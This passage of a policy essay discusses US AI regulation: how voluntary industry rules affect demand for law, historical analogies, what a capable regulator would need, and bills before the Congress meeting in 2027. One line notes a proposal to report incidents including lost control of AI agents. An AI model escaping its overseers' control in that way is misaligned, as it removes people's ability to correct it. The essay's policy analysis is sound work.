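Someone who wants to improve the state must also decide whether to welcome private rules in the meantime. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether companies can prevent strict laws by adopting modest rules of their own. In their experiments, modest voluntary environmental programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek tougher government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined.

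Wide membership makes self-regulation useful for safety, but going by that last result, it also seems to be what most weakens demand for a law. Most leading American developers have signed the White House Accord, so it could have this effect. But the experiments measured what people wanted, not what legislatures later did, and they concerned environmental programmes, which are more familiar than AI audits.

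Malhotra's own summary for Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019) mentions the e-cigarette company Juul as an example. In November 2018 Juul stopped supplying shops with most of its flavours as federal regulators prepared restrictions. It may have hoped to avoid tougher rules, but within 14 months Congress had raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21, and regulators had moved against most flavoured cartridges.

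Delay can still do harm. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, by the economists Egorov and Harstad, models companies, activists and a regulator together, and finds that self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long the delay is. Suppose private rules would prevent 40 break-ins a year and a law would prevent 80. With no private rules, a law arrives after two years and prevents 240 break-ins by the end of the fifth year. If private rules start at once but delay the law until the end of the third year, the five-year total rises to 280. If they delay it for all five years, the total falls to 200.

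Private rules can also become law. Merchants used private arbitrators long before courts reliably enforced their decisions, and Friedman notes that companies complied to protect their reputations. A company that ignored a verdict would struggle to get anyone to sign another contract with it. New York made agreements to arbitrate enforceable in 1920, and Congress did the same for much of American commerce in 1925.

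Boilers are a closer comparison with AI, because they killed bystanders. A boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people in 1905, and the state wrote boiler rules two years later. In 1915 a private engineering society published a national code, which states and cities gradually adopted as law. Manufacturers had good reason to want a single code, since without one they had to build to different rules in different places.

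AI developers have a similar reason to want a single set of tests. Legislators could use the Accord's minimum standards, due in January 2027, as a first draft. Limits on the pace of development are less likely to spread this way.

### What a better state would need

**Staff and pay** come first, because every other improvement depends on people who understand the models. Hiring 200 specialists at $1 million a year each, far above the present federal limit, would cost the US government $200 million a year. In the earlier example, releasing the model early left the world $14 billion worse off on average, so the team would pay for itself if it had a 1-in-70 chance each year of stopping one such release.

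Congress has exempted agencies from federal pay scales before, including several financial regulators. Industry fees could cover the cost, as they do for most of the nuclear regulator's budget. In the United States, however, drug companies pay a large share of the cost of reviewing new medicines, and they negotiate with the Food and Drug Administration over how quickly it should finish. An AI regulator would be more independent if Congress set the fee and the companies had no say in the timetable.

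Officials could also learn by building models themselves. *On the Need for an AI Public Option* calls for a programme that the government would fund and direct, using experts in federal agencies. The government would then depend less on companies for knowledge, but the programme would be expensive and could add another competitor to the AI race.

Testers need a legal right of access, so that a company can't end an inspection by withdrawing permission. The right should cover models still in training and those that only the company's staff use, since the break-ins of summer 2026 happened before the models involved were released.

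**Incident reporting** works best when people aren't afraid to report. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator usually waives penalties for accidental violations that pilots report promptly. Incident reporting for AI would also need a rule that companies keep records of what their agents do.

The power to halt a model before or after release is the hardest improvement to design, because an official could abuse it. Friedman thinks no government stays limited for long, and the Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic gives developers a reason to agree. An order could take effect at once, but abuse would be harder if the official had to publish reasons, a judge reviewed the order quickly, and it expired after, say, 30 days unless a judge extended it.

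**Protection from capture** may mean replacing an agency while keeping the state. Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States. Congress abolished it and gave the safety work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. This removed an obvious conflict of interest, though it did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident four years later. Limits on the jobs regulators can take after leaving government also help. Certain senior federal bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they examined, and Congress could require the same of people who test AI models.

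### What the new Congress is considering

The Congress that meets in January 2027 has proposals for most of this list. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes these among many others:

| Need | Proposal | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Revive the US Digital Service to advise agencies on AI | Rep.-elect Scott Wiener |
| Testing | Have NIST lead a process to test and verify models | Sen. Mark Warner |
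| Incident reporting | Make developers report incidents promptly, including lost control of AI agents | Sen. Maria Cantwell |
| Power to halt | Let the commerce secretary suspend work that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" (FRONTIER Act) | Rep. Jay Obernolte |
| Power to halt | Let the homeland security secretary shut down systems that cause certain catastrophes (AI Kill Switch Act) | Rep. Ted Lieu |
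| Protection from capture | Create an independent AI safety agency | Sen.-elect Abdul El-Sayed |

The two powers to halt would apply at different times. The FRONTIER Act would cover development and internal use as well as release, so an official could in principle act during testing. The power in Lieu's bill would apply once an AI system is already causing a catastrophe. Using it then might limit the damage from a spreading cyberattack but would be too late for harm that happens all at once.

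A bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. Companies that normally gain from delay in Congress would then want the agency created quickly, though they might also lobby for a weak one.

The clearest gap is pay. Wiener's revived Digital Service would bring in technical advisers, but Crowell & Moring mention no bill that would raise federal salaries for AI specialists.

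A safety bill would also need Republican support. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so 56 Democrats would need at least four Republicans. President Trump, who wants AI companies to police themselves, could veto whatever passed. If every member voted, overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. But Lau and colleagues cite a report that Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, may advance a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, its Republican co-author.

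Democrats also disagree about which committees should handle AI. Rep. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, hasn't ruled out a special House committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against it to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI.

Other issues also draw attention away from safety. In November, voters passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, and legislators have bills on electricity prices, jobs and chip exports to consider. Companies are also adapting to the new majority, and Nvidia has been looking for Democratic lobbyists.

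But the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants compulsory incident reports, AI liability rules and government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Their support could make it easier for Republicans to vote for a bill.

A new agency would also need time to open. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took a year to begin work after Congress created it in 2010. More than two dozen House members from both parties have already formed an AI safety caucus, which plans to respond to incidents by calling on its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies.
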